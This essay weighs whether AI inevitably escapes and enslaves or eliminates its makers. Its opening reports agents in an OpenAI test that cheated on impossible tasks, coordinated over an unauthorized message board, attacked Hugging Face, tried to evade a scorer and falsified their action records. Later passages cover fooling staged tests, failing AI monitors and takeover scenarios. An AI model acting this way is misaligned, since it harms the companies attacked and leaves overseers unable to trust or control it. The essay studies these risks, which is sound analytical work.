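OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for its cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Unintended flaws in the test made some agents' tasks impossible. Many of these agents looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could communicate. Roughly 1,200 agents eventually used an unauthorized message board, and by the afternoon of July 11, about 60% of its content was about the attack.

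The agents were surprisingly organized. One became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Nine of 30 agents METR chose at random had received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. They also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found falsified passages, all small, in roughly 7% of the transcripts.

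The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI initially said the hundreds of agents that attacked a company wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly interested in the automatic scorer, which they believed would check whether they had reached their answers in the intended way. They were trying to get around this check, but as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never switched one on.

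This is instrumental convergence on a modest scale. The agents pursued allies, information and concealment, all of which were useful for getting a passing score. The attack also weakens Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o, because METR describes agents that joined in despite recognizing that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. But his main objection still stands, because seeking a good score, even by breaking into a company, falls far short of seeking to disempower humanity.

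The agents METR studied were not typical of OpenAI's agents. Most were copies of an internal model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", and Redwood Research estimates that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. OpenAI chose the transcripts, mostly by searching for agents that had used the message board. These were a small minority of the agents it launched, so METR's findings don't show how the others would have behaved if they had found the board. According to Defense One (2026), OpenAI also says that the tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. However, The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents, at all the major AI companies, in which agents acted against the clear intentions of developers or users.

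### What a contained failure can show

OpenAI kept the kind of control that the inevitability claim says an AI's makers must lose. After the incident, it deactivated the main model and restricted access to it, and it later paused some of its other work.

But the response came late. Redwood Research notes that agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May. After the attack on Hugging Face, agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure between July 13 and July 19. Many of the agents' runs did end early on July 12, but METR doesn't know why.

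An optimist can say that the failure was visible and recoverable, so OpenAI could learn from it before building anything more dangerous, while a pessimist can say that it was visible only because the agents weren't good enough at hiding it. Fewer incidents with a later, more capable model wouldn't settle the disagreement, because either better training or better concealment could explain them. To settle it, makers would need a way to check a system's goals that didn't depend on its behavior.

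Testing gives only limited assurance. If a system gets through 3,000 tests without a serious violation, its makers can be 95% confident only that it commits one less than about once in 1,000 tasks. Making violations 100 times rarer may not be enough either. If a system performs ten million tasks a day and would attempt a serious break-in once in 10,000 tasks, that improvement would still leave ten attempts a day instead of a thousand. That may be tolerable when people can recover from each attempt, but a superhuman AI might need only one successful attempt to escape their control.

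These figures also assume that the tests resemble the situations the system will face later. Makers can't safely test an AI by giving it a real chance to take permanent control. They can stage one, but an AI that could recognize a staged test would have a reason to pass it whatever its goal was. Makers would therefore find it hardest to test how an AI behaves with near-absolute power, the condition that makes Tarsney's argument predictive.

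One possible solution is to have AI monitor AI, and METR's investigation was an unplanned test of this. The researchers had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind a small share of the attack. One agent missed a large amount of data. Another described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. When METR asked a further agent to review this description, it suggested that the description might have made the act sound too worrying. METR saw no sign that any agent had deliberately lied, but it couldn't rule this out.

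Still, METR says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. If makers can build reliable assistants at each level of ability, they may be able to supervise systems they couldn't understand on their own. But adding more assistants won't help much if they have the same faults as the systems they monitor.

Hugging Face's engineers tried to use OpenAI's tools to work out how the agents had got in, but OpenAI's safeguards against misuse blocked them, Defense One reports. They used a Chinese open-weight model instead, one that anybody can download and run. So restrictions on AI can also hold back the people defending against it.

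Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she personally considered the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one we will get. She could be right, but it is hard to infer from one incident how many warnings will follow. The attack strengthens one part of the general argument, that training can produce agents that pursue an ordinary goal by means their makers never wanted. It provides much less evidence about whether makers will have learned to prevent this by the time they build superhuman AI.

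### Makers who are not human

Much of this argument doesn't depend on human biology. If orthogonality is true, it applies to minds in general. Any AI with a task to finish has some reason to stay on until it finishes. If its makers judge it only by its behavior, several goals will always fit what they have seen. No species can safely stage a real takeover to test its AI.

Other parts depend on how humans happen to build AI. We train large networks whose inner workings are hard to read, but another species might spend thousands of years designing a mind piece by piece, knowing what each piece was for. It could still make mistakes, but it would have a better chance of finding them before switching the machine on. It might also give its machines only short, limited tasks, like fetching milk, rather than the open-ended goals that make resources and survival useful.

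A species' institutions also affect whether it learns of its AI's failures. OpenAI invited outside investigators voluntarily, under an agreement that let it redact non-public information. A stricter species might require such investigations after every incident, while one with a single AI builder and no outside investigators might never hear about the first failure. Boudry thinks any alien species would probably be a product of blind natural selection and could be as selfish and aggressive as we are. Selfishness and aggression would make races between rival makers more likely, but they wouldn't determine what goals the makers gave their machines.

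Over a few thousand years, what probably matters most is how quickly the makers learn. Suppose they build 100 generations of superhuman AI, and each generation has a 1% chance of escaping their control for good. The chance that at least one escapes is 63%. If the risk starts at 1% but halves with every generation, the total chance is only about 2%. An early system that accepts correction could help its makers supervise the next one, which might bring the risk down quickly. But each generation would also be better at evading supervision, so the risk could rise instead.

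Nobody can calculate the chance of losing control from arguments like these. A chance of roughly 70% over a few thousand years seems reasonable for a species that trains AI it can't inspect while racing against rivals, including cases where the species gradually hands over control. I would put the chance well below half for a patient species that understands its machines before it runs them.

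## Would a ruling AI enslave, eliminate or keep its makers?

According to the inevitability claim, an AI that escaped its makers' control would enslave or eliminate them. These are only two of many possible outcomes, and they rest on different assumptions. An AI that didn't care about its makers would enslave them only if their work was worth more to it than the resources needed to keep them alive. It would have a reason to eliminate them if they used more resources than they produced, or if they threatened it.

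### When slavery pays

A superhuman AI might have a use for workers who are worse than it at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose that in a day an AI can produce 100 units of research or clean 20 rooms, while one of its makers can produce 1 unit or clean 1 room. The AI gives up 5 units of research for every room it cleans, whereas the maker gives up only 1. If the maker cleans a room that the AI would otherwise have cleaned, the AI can produce 5 more units of research.

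But the maker has to eat, and food takes land and energy. If the AI gained 5 units of research a day from the maker's work but could produce 8 with that land and energy, it would be better off without the maker. If it could produce only 3, keeping the maker would leave it 2 units a day ahead.

Slaves also need guarding. If $v$ is the value of a maker's work, $u$ the value of the maker's upkeep in its best alternative use, and $g$ the cost of guarding, slavery pays only if

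$$v > u + g$$

Even if the makers' work were useful to an AI, hiring them might cost less than enslaving them. If upkeep costs 3 units a day and guarding costs 1, a slave costs 4, so the AI would do better to hire someone willing to do the same work for 3.5. Slavery therefore makes economic sense only if the makers are productive, cheap to keep and less expensive to force than to hire.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that human work will probably stop covering its upkeep in the long run. The essay considers AI that can replace people in every kind of work, and uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

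$$Y = A L^a K^b W^c, \qquad a + b + c = 1$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is labor (including AI labor), $K$ is capital such as factories, and $W$ is land, which is fixed in supply. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output. If $c$ is 0.2, and labor and capital grow a thousandfold on the same land, wages fall to about a quarter of their old level unless technology becomes four times as productive.

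Technology has kept wages above subsistence since the Industrial Revolution, and Epoch AI's essay says it may keep doing so for many years. It can't do so forever, because productivity would have to keep growing, and even 1% growth a year would multiply it about nine trillion times in 3,000 years. The essay's guess is a one in three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. When all workers are human, wages can't stay that low for long, because starvation makes workers scarce. Machine workers don't starve, so wages could stay below subsistence once machines compete for the same jobs.

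Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) reaches a less gloomy result, in which people may keep some kinds of work and wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. That wage is above zero but may not be enough to live on. The economics writer Noah Smith has argued that comparative advantage will keep people employed, but *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* points out that he makes an exception for cases where people and AI compete for a scarce resource such as energy.

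Slavery is most plausible soon after a takeover. An AI that gained power before it had enough robots would need its makers to dig ore and repair power stations, though that is also when they could do it the most damage by refusing to work. Once it had enough robots, it could build willing workers, as Moravec noted, and would no longer need to coerce its makers. Slavery might therefore last decades, which would still satisfy the claim, but it probably wouldn't be permanent.

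### Horses and ants

Horses show what can happen to workers whose upkeep exceeds the value of their work. The United States had well over 20 million horses and mules around 1915, but only about 3 million by 1960. Trucks and tractors did the same work for less, and farmers could put land that had grown feed to other uses. Owners bred fewer horses and sent many to slaughter, though nobody set out to exterminate them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* uses the case to argue that "no iron law of economics" guarantees enough jobs for people or pay above any particular level.

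Unlike horses, people can own land and shares, vote for pensions and decide how many children to have, so they could live well without wages. But a ruling AI could take away their property and their votes, so the comparison with horses fits a species that has lost control better than it fits today's workers.

Horse numbers have also recovered to several million since 1960, because richer Americans keep horses for riding and sport. An owner who enjoys animals will support them even when their work is worth nothing. The makers' fate, once their work loses its value, could likewise depend on whether the AI likes them.

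People who expect AI to ignore or kill us often say that humans don't trade with ants. "We Don't Trade With Ants" (Katja Grace, AI Impacts, 2023) argues that they get the reason wrong, and that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or promise to pay them. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning pipes, chasing away other insects and finding leaks inside walls. A colony of a million eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 of sugar. Grace guesses that for $5 a day it could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. We can't get this work by force, because all we can take from ants is dirt and crumbs.

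An AI could talk to its makers, whereas ants can't understand us. Even a simple offer like "move over there and we won't kill you" could save both sides trouble. Grace concedes that people may eventually have less to offer AI than ants could offer us, because AI may by then do everything better.

Even with good communication, a maker whose work yields 5 units and whose upkeep takes 8 is still a net loss. Communication does make the makers more useful before they become a net loss, and it makes them easier to move out of the way. It also makes them easier to enslave, because an AI can threaten only a creature that understands threats. Grace's argument is therefore good evidence against automatic extermination, but it doesn't show that the AI would trade fairly with its makers instead.

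### Reasons to eliminate the makers

One reason a ruling AI might eliminate its makers is that they compete with it for resources. Human farming takes up more than a third of Earth's land, so while an AI is confined to its makers' planet, they could be using much of what it needs. Garrett suggests that an AI in this situation might see its makers as a nuisance.

An AI would give up much less by sparing its makers once it could use resources in space. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that collected nearly all the rest could leave the planet alone and give up almost no energy. The danger from this motive is therefore greatest after the AI takes over and before it expands into space, unless the makers can get by on less land in the meantime.

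But an AI that could spare its makers with little loss would still need a reason to do so. A person could easily step around an anthill and may still walk straight through it. Training might provide a reason by giving the AI some concern for its makers. Even very weak concern could be enough to make it give up one part in two billion, though not a third of the planet. The concern would also have to be of the right kind. An AI that valued only its makers' contentment might keep a few thousand of them permanently sedated.

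The makers could also threaten the AI. They might sabotage it or, more seriously, build a second superhuman AI with different goals, since they already know how to build one. The AI could therefore have a reason to act against them even if they were using nothing it wanted.

A ruling AI could usually stop its makers from building a rival without killing them. A rival would require advanced chips and large data centers, and an AI powerful enough to hunt down billions of people could presumably seize a few factories. Greater ability would make it easier to disarm and guard people as well as to kill them. Killing them might still be safer over thousands of years, because surviving makers could build a rival if the guards ever failed.

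Some optimists cite nature, where most species avoid or ignore each other and few try to wipe each other out. People and jellyfish, for example, can hurt each other but mostly keep apart. Most such pairs are weak evidence, though, because the species want different things or live in different places. Species that lived where people wanted to farm or hunt are a closer comparison, and many of them have lost most of their range or died out.

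Bargaining could save the makers if the AI would lose something by fighting them. Suppose the disputed resources are worth 100, the AI has a 95% chance of winning, and each side would lose 5 by fighting, whoever won. War is then worth 90 to the AI and nothing to the makers, so both would do better with a deal that gave the AI 92 and the makers 8. If the AI were 99.9% sure to win and would lose only 0.1 by fighting, it would refuse to leave the makers more than 0.2. That could still be a comfortable share if the disputed resources were the entire solar system.

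The bargain would be hard to maintain. An AI with a 95% chance of winning this year may have a 100% chance in ten years, and would then have no reason to keep its promise. The bargain would be safer if other powerful AI systems punished promise-breakers, or if the makers had built an AI that keeps its word. The makers would have to arrange either of these before losing control.

### Subjection without conquest

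The makers could also become subjects without a war or a deliberate takeover. Samuel Butler described this in 1863 in a partly satirical letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, which The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, published under the pen name Cellarius. He called the machines' attendants slaves. The machines didn't give orders, but people built their lives around looking after them and spent their working days improving them.

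Butler expected machines to rule kindly. He thought people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably be better off than in their "present wild state". Machines would need people to feed them, repair them and above all help them reproduce, so they would benefit from treating people well. He admitted that machines might one day reproduce without help, but thought this very remote. Factories that built robots with no human workers would remove the reason he gave for machines to treat people well.

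He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, our servitude had already begun. But people can't do without the electricity grid either, and they aren't its slaves. Dependence becomes more dangerous when the thing people depend on makes decisions.

In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how such dependence could grow even if AI systems never coordinate to seize power. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If a culture's ideas left its members unable to feed themselves, the culture used to die out with them. As AI replaces people in these roles, this reason for serving them weakens.

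Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, summarizes how this would happen. In the economy, people lose their jobs and then their part in business decisions. In culture, AI produces more of what people watch and read, and may exploit their weaknesses. In politics, AI runs an efficient bureaucracy that no longer needs citizens to take part. Losses in one area can cause losses in another, because people with less money have less influence over politicians, who then have less reason to protect people's incomes.

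If taxes on wages supply 70% of a government's revenue, a general strike threatens most of its budget. If those taxes supply 5% and machines keep the power stations running, the government can wait for the strikers to give up.

This could start before people compete directly with independent machines. *Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI. Such a team's work might reflect its human members' values less well than work they did alone, yet win because the team is faster. Other people would then have to adopt the same methods to keep up.

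A paper on taxing AI, *Position* (2026), compares the result to states that live on oil money and so rely less on their citizens' work. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries better illustrate a different danger, because their governments have given citizens a good deal of money and services but little power to replace their rulers. The paper recommends that governments tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after people. Such a tax could pay for everyone's upkeep, but it wouldn't by itself give anyone control over how the state spent the rest of the money.

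### Would everyone lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay, accepts that people may stop earning wages but denies that they would all lose power, because by default people will own the companies, land and computers. Their AI systems could invest for them, and if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. Owners would also decide what culture to pay for. On this view, most people might lose their influence, but a small human elite would keep or increase its own.

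The critic doubts that this elite would give up power without noticing. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and honest AI advisers could warn them that they were about to lose control. The critic therefore estimates that a world in which AI does what its owners intend, but everyone loses power anyway, is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. If the critic is right about the elite, the inevitability claim fails in that case, because the rulers would still belong to the species that built the AI.

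Defenders of the hypothesis reply that people can own something on paper without controlling it. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but he doesn't decide how much it takes or how the money is spent. In the same way, a shareholder might own a fortune that AI managers invested, under laws that AI officials wrote and enforced. The comparison is weak in one respect, because English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters executed one in 1649, and others drove out another in 1688. The elite might fight back too, though that would be hard if their army were made up of machines that obeyed the state's AI.

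Giving everyone a loyal personal AI would run into a similar problem. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a reply by a member of Kulveit's group, points out that companies and states would have AI too, and could afford far more computing power. Today a clever individual can sometimes outwit a large company because the company also relies on human brains. A person with a cheap AI would have less chance against a company with the best one. The reply concludes that personal AI would help a little, but that people would also need something like a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful.

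Jedlička instead criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for assuming a society that slides toward disaster without much opposition. They include feedback that makes the loss of power worse but leave out feedback that could slow it. People who expect AI to take their jobs might strike, vote for bans or sabotage data centers long before AI could run the economy. Jedlička calls such a sudden social break a "social singularity" and argues that fear of advanced AI might cause one before the technology arrives.

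Over a few thousand years, a species would have many chances to resist AI control and many chances to delegate more work to AI. The critical essay notes that a gradual loss of power gives people time to understand it and use AI to correct it. But resistance works best while people still do necessary work, and each year of delegation could make the next attempt harder. A species might recover from several partial losses of control but not from one that came after machines could do the necessary work without it.

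### Outcomes between slavery and death

An AI that ruled its makers would have other options besides slavery and elimination.

| Outcome | What would make it likely | Does it fit "enslaves or eliminates"? |
|---|---|---|
| Slavery | Work is worth more than upkeep, and force is cheaper than pay | Yes |
| Elimination | The makers are in the way or dangerous, and the AI cares little about them | Yes |
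| Mutualism | Each side gains, and pay is cheaper than force | No |
| Guardianship | The AI cares about its makers but keeps the important decisions | Disputed |
| Merger | Makers join their minds or bodies to machines | Only if the machines force them or replace them |

Mutualism benefits both sides and doesn't require them to be equally powerful. Beekeepers, for example, give honeybees hives and get honey and pollination. But mutualism based on work has the same economic limit as slavery, because each maker has to produce more than its upkeep requires. It would last longer if the makers offered something machines couldn't replace, such as company that the AI valued because it came from biological beings.

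Guardianship has no such limit, because a guardian spends resources on someone without expecting a return. One commenter on the reply about personal AI hopes humans will live something like the well-kept pets in Moravec's forecast, but assumes that nearly all AI systems value human survival and well-being for their own sake. Guardianship is therefore most likely if the makers give AI good goals but fail to keep control of it.

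Whether makers kept in comfort by a ruling AI are enslaved depends on what makes slavery wrong. If it is forced labor or cruelty, they are not slaves. But some political philosophers have long argued that a slave with a kind master is still a slave, because the master can become cruel at any time. A ruling AI would have that kind of power over an entire species.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accounts for this by treating permanent disempowerment as an outcome separate from extinction and collapse. People might be numerous and prosperous but have no meaningful influence over civilization's direction and no realistic way to regain it. The paper rates human influence from 0 to 1 and acknowledges that the rating involves moral judgments about which forms of influence matter.

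The inevitability claim treats loss of control and enslavement as separate steps, so a better test of enslavement is how much the makers can still decide about their own lives. A foreign resident who can't vote isn't a slave if she can choose her work, marry, move away and take the government to court. Makers who had such freedoms under an AI would be disempowered but not enslaved. If the AI decided where they lived and whether they had children, they would be subjugated, even if it fed them well. The right to sue might protect the makers less than it protects the foreign resident, because the AI would also act as the court.

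Merger resembles Kurzweil's version of succession, so whether it eliminates anyone depends on consent and on whether the copies are the same people.

If a species permanently loses control to its AI, the AI seems about as likely as not to enslave or eliminate it within a few thousand years. Most of that probability is for elimination before the AI expands into space. If living under a benevolent guardian also counts as enslavement, the total rises to perhaps 90%, and mutualism and voluntary merger make up most of the rest.

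## What one planet and a silent sky can show

The most direct way to test the inevitability claim would be to count cases. Records of a thousand industrial species would show how many had built superhuman AI and what happened to those that did. The record contains only one species, which has built AI but hasn't been enslaved or eliminated by it. Nobody has seen the last two steps completed, with either a good or a bad ending.

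### One case, seen from the inside

Human survival so far is almost no evidence against the claim. AI research got its name in 1956, about 70 years ago. Suppose the claim is true, and AI is equally likely to take over in any of the 3,000 years after that date. Humans would then have had a 97.7% chance of still being in charge today. If the claim is false, that chance is at most 100%. Someone who initially gave the claim a 50% probability should therefore still give it at least 49.4%.

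The human case is also not a random sample. Only an industrial species can build radio telescopes and worry about AI, so every species that asks this question will find that its own planet reached industry. We therefore can't estimate the odds of that step from Earth alone. Similarly, a species that its AI has already wiped out can't ask the question, so any species that does ask will find that it has survived so far.

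We also can't learn from a single case how much species vary. A visitor who had met one human would have a rough idea of how tall humans are, but no idea how much their heights differ. The claim covers every such species, so it requires that differences between them don't change the outcome.

If astronomers found 59 species, chosen without bias, and all had met the predicted end, they could be 95% confident that at least 95% of species do. For the same confidence about 99% of species, they would need 299. A human catastrophe would supply only one case. A human success would refute the strict reading, but nobody could be sure of it until the deadline had passed, a few thousand years from now.

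### Garrett's calculation

With no other planets to examine closely, Garrett uses the absence of signals, and he puts his short lifetimes for civilizations into the Drake equation as $L$. The astronomical factors multiply to about 0.1 a year, and Garrett considers them relatively well established. For the combined chance of life, intelligence and technology he also takes 0.1, which he calls highly optimistic. The number of civilizations using radio in our galaxy at one time is then

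$$N \approx 0.1 \times 0.1 \times L = 0.01\,L$$

If $L$ is 100 to 200 years, there would be only one or two civilizations, including ours. With so few, it would not be surprising that radio searches have found nobody.

But many other figures fit the silence equally well. Garrett mentions that biologists suggest values for the life factors many orders of magnitude below 0.1. The smaller those factors are, the longer civilizations can last without filling the galaxy with signals.

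| Combined chance of life, intelligence and technology | Lifetime that gives one detectable civilization |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 years |
| 0.001 | 10,000 years |
| One in a million | 10 million years |
| One in a billion | 10 billion years |

In the last row, a typical civilization lasts about as long as the Sun, yet the sky is as quiet as in the first row. We can infer something from the silence about the product of the factors, but very little about $L$ alone.

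The general rule for weighing two explanations of the same observation is

$$\frac{P(\text{AI} \mid \text{silence})}{P(\text{rarity} \mid \text{silence})} = \frac{P(\text{AI})}{P(\text{rarity})} \times \frac{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{AI})}{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{rarity})}$$

Here "AI" means that civilizations are common but AI soon ends them, and "rarity" means that they hardly ever arise. If each explanation makes silence 95% likely, the last fraction is 1, so the silence doesn't change the odds between them. Garrett's calculation shows that his hypothesis is consistent with the silence, but so is its main rival.

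A short $L$ can also have harmless causes. A civilization that switched from broadcast towers to optical fiber might go quiet after 150 years of radio and then flourish for a million more. Our searches would also miss many civilizations that are still transmitting. Garrett points out that radio leakage like ours is extremely hard to detect even from nearby stars, and that large radio dishes cover only a small patch of sky at a time.

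### Where are the machines?

A more serious problem, which Gilster raised, is that machines that replace a civilization should themselves be visible. Katja Grace made this objection in 2010, and *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains it for newcomers. (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI", meaning an AI whose goals are bad for its makers.) If an AI killed its makers and then spread through space, that would be the kind of visible expansion the Great Filter is supposed to prevent. The post quotes Hanson as writing that a future disaster "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible".

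Suppose that ten civilizations in our galaxy reached superhuman AI long before us, and that each had a 50% chance of leaving machines we could see by now. If their fates were independent, the chance that we would see nothing is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. If there were no earlier civilizations, we would certainly see nothing. Someone who first gave these two possibilities equal odds should, after seeing nothing, be about 99.9% sure that nobody came before us.

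The silence is therefore strong evidence against there having been both many earlier civilizations and machines visible to us, but it doesn't show which of the two assumptions is wrong. The LessWrong post describes this as a trade-off. The more confident people are that the filter lies ahead of us, the less they should expect hostile AI to be the main danger. Those who remain convinced that hostile AI is the main danger should conclude that very few civilizations got as far as ours.

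A defender of the inevitability claim can accept this conclusion, since the claim can be true even if toolmakers are rare. But if no toolmakers came before us, the defender can't cite the silent sky as evidence, because there was no earlier species that could have fallen to its AI or escaped it.

The objection doesn't show that species usually survive building AI, either. A species that kept control of its AI could also send machines to other stars. If half of all surviving species and half of all ruling AIs left something visible, the silence would be equally likely whichever outcome was normal. The silence would favor survival only if ruling AIs were more likely than surviving species to leave something visible. That may be so, but we have no data on it.

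### If the AI dies too

AI could still explain the silence if it perishes along with its makers, as it would in Garrett's accidental nuclear war. This would have to happen very reliably. For ten earlier civilizations to have an even chance of leaving a silent sky, each needs a 93% chance of leaving nothing visible, and for a thousand civilizations, each needs a 99.93% chance. The timing is also a problem, because an AI that eliminates its makers has to be robust enough to do so and then fail before it can establish itself anywhere else.

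To explain a silent sky, the disaster also has to be thorough. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson notes that Earth will probably support life for another 1.5 billion years. A catastrophe that killed every human but spared many other animals might only cause a delay, since another species as capable as humans could evolve. If a new toolmaking species appeared every 100 million years, Earth would get 15 more attempts. Even if each attempt had a 90% chance of ending without visible machines, the chance of all 15 ending that way would be only about 21%.

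In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) proposes a gentler ending, in which an intelligent species invents medicine and contraception, has fewer children, and gradually dies out. Machines take over more of its work as the population shrinks. But they never become conscious, so they remain tools and stop working when their last users are gone.

If Dougan is right, the inevitability claim is false, because the makers die out from a falling birth rate rather than from anything their machines do. But his explanation needs birth rates to stay low in every group of every species. If 1% of a population has three children per couple, everyone else has one and a half, and children follow their parents' habits, the descendants of the larger families will be the majority after seven generations. Dougan also treats consciousness as necessary for spreading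 through space, but it doesn't seem to be. A probe that could mine an asteroid and copy itself would spread whether or not it felt anything. He suggests restating the Fermi paradox as the conclusion that machines will not become conscious, because otherwise we would see them colonizing the universe. But we would also see no colonization by machines if nobody had ever built intelligent ones.

### Machines that stay at home

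Rees and Livio think machines might survive for billions of years without going anywhere we would notice. They argue in Scientific American that natural selection made biological creatures competitive, but that machines won't evolve by natural selection and so need not be aggressive or expansionist. Machines might instead lead "quiet, contemplative lives". They might also prefer deep space to a planet, since they would need neither air nor liquid water and could build large structures more easily without gravity.

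This fits peaceful succession better than the inevitability claim. An AI that removed its makers for their energy and space, as Garrett's might, would find vastly more of both beyond its own planet, and it would be odd for it to stop seeking them once its makers were dead. An AI might instead kill its makers only to stop them from switching it off, then carry on with some small task at home. But a contemplative AI is much more likely never to have attacked anyone.

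The standard reply to Rees and Livio, given by a commenter in the discussion *Note that AI is certainly not a great filter*, is that the universe's usable energy is limited and an AI could serve almost any goal better with more of it. Stars radiate most of their energy into empty space, so the commenter expects a superhuman AI to capture that energy or even turn the stars off. "Almost any goal" is too strong, for the reason Gallow gave in his quart-of-milk example, but a few AIs whose goals required a lot of energy would be enough to make the sky look different. Machines that spread by copying themselves would also face selection after all, as Moravec expected. Distance would make selection hard to prevent, because two copies 1,000 light-years apart need 2,000 years to exchange a question and an answer.

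*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) presents nearly the opposite picture from Rees and Livio, and also offers it as a solution to the paradox. In most of its simulations, which were based on the Drake equation, AI spread so much faster than biological life that it became practically ubiquitous in the Milky Way. Such an AI would probably see an unrelated biological species as neither a threat nor a resource, so it would ignore the species or study it. That might explain why nobody has contacted us, but not why we see nothing, since an AI that ignored us could still be visible. The paper also supposes that such an AI might have the mandate of maximizing its makers' chance of survival, so machines that filled the galaxy could still be serving the species that built them.

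A species that controls its AI might also keep it at home. Hanson's post describes disasters of "too much coordination", in which a world government forbids expansion for as long as its species lasts. The government might fear that colonists around other stars would escape its control and eventually outgrow it. Hanson thinks this is unlikely, but not obviously less likely than the death of all life on Earth. A species under such a government could completely control its AI and still be invisible to us.

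### Quiet expansion

Perhaps the machines did spread, but in a way that is hard to see. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) considers what a civilization could do once AI runs mines and factories beyond its home planet with little help from biological beings. He guesses that humans are 50 to 200 years from this point.

After that, spreading takes little energy. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly what sunlight delivers to a square kilometer of space near Earth in nine hours. There are about 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years, so a civilization that launched one probe a year could send one to each in 10,000 years. If each successful probe built two or three more from local materials, they would establish between a million and a billion outposts within a few million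 years. A probe at that speed could cross the whole galaxy in about 10 million years, a thousandth of the galaxy's age.

Ivliev wrote partly in response to the astronomer Sergey Popov, who argued in May 2026 that civilizations will hand their most complex decisions to AI. As Ivliev describes it, Popov's view is that rational AI would have no interest in a galactic empire, because the motives for building one are mostly prestige and romance. Ivliev agrees about empires but thinks that a rational AI would still want backups. His condition for sending them is

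$$pV > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that a local catastrophe destroys a civilization without backups, $V$ is the value the civilization places on its survival and its knowledge, and $c$ is the cost of the probes. Since $c$ is tiny, even a small risk is enough to justify the program.

The condition leaves out the possibility that the backups fail, which matters little while launching them takes so little energy. It also leaves out the more important risk that a distant copy may become a rival. An AI that had eliminated its makers partly to prevent them from building a competitor might hesitate to build one itself. It could send simple probes that only observed and stored records, but these would be less useful as backups.

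Ivliev thinks at least some old civilizations would have sent probes our way, and that the simplest reason we haven't found any is that no such civilization arose within reach of us. On his account, the difficult step comes before autonomous industry in space, and AI could be one of several things that make it difficult. He does not conclude that AI is the filter and that its machines are everywhere, unnoticed.

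How much the absence of probes shows depends on how thoroughly we have searched. The G-HAT survey used infrared data from NASA's WISE satellite to look for galaxies in which a civilization turns much of the starlight into waste heat, and found no obvious case. That is reasonable evidence against machines that rebuild whole galaxies. Searches for small objects in our own solar system have barely begun, although Davies and Wagner have suggested looking through detailed images of the Moon. If existing searches have only a 1% chance of noticing a quiet civilization's probes, then with ten such civilizations we would still find nothing about 90% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the visible machines considered earlier. Ivliev objects that hidden probes would require every civilization to stay below our limits of detection, but our searches are so limited that this would take little effort.

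### Perhaps nobody came before us

None of these explanations is needed if civilizations are extremely rare. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued in a 2018 paper that the silence seems paradoxical mainly because people put single best guesses into the Drake equation when the true values are highly uncertain.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" illustrates the error with a made-up galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance that a star has a civilization is the product of nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is exactly 0.1, the average of that range, the expected number of civilizations is 100 and the chance of an empty galaxy is less than 1 in $10^{43}$. But if each factor is equally likely to take any value in its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time. The expected number is still 100, because a few very crowded galaxies make up for many sparse ones.

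The real uncertainties are much larger, especially about how often life begins. After allowing for them and for the silence itself, Sandberg and his co-authors put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at between 53% and 99.6%, and in the observable universe at between 39% and 85%. The ranges are wide because the researchers used two methods, one based on published estimates and the other on their own reading of the science. Under either method, we don't need AI or any other special cause to explain an empty sky.

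The physicist Brandon Carter had proposed a reason for rarity in 1983. Suppose that intelligence requires several evolutionary steps, each so improbable that it would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. Most planets never complete them. On the few that do, the steps tend to be spread fairly evenly over the available time, and so is the time left over at the end. With $n$ hard steps and a habitable period of $T$, the expected time remaining is

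$$\frac{T}{n+1}$$

Earth has been habitable for roughly 4 billion years. If it stays habitable for Hanson's 1.5 billion more, the total window $T$ is about 5.5 billion years. Three hard steps would leave an expected 1.4 billion years after the last one, which is close to Hanson's figure. If each step takes 100 billion years on average, only about one suitable planet in 36,000 completes all three in time.

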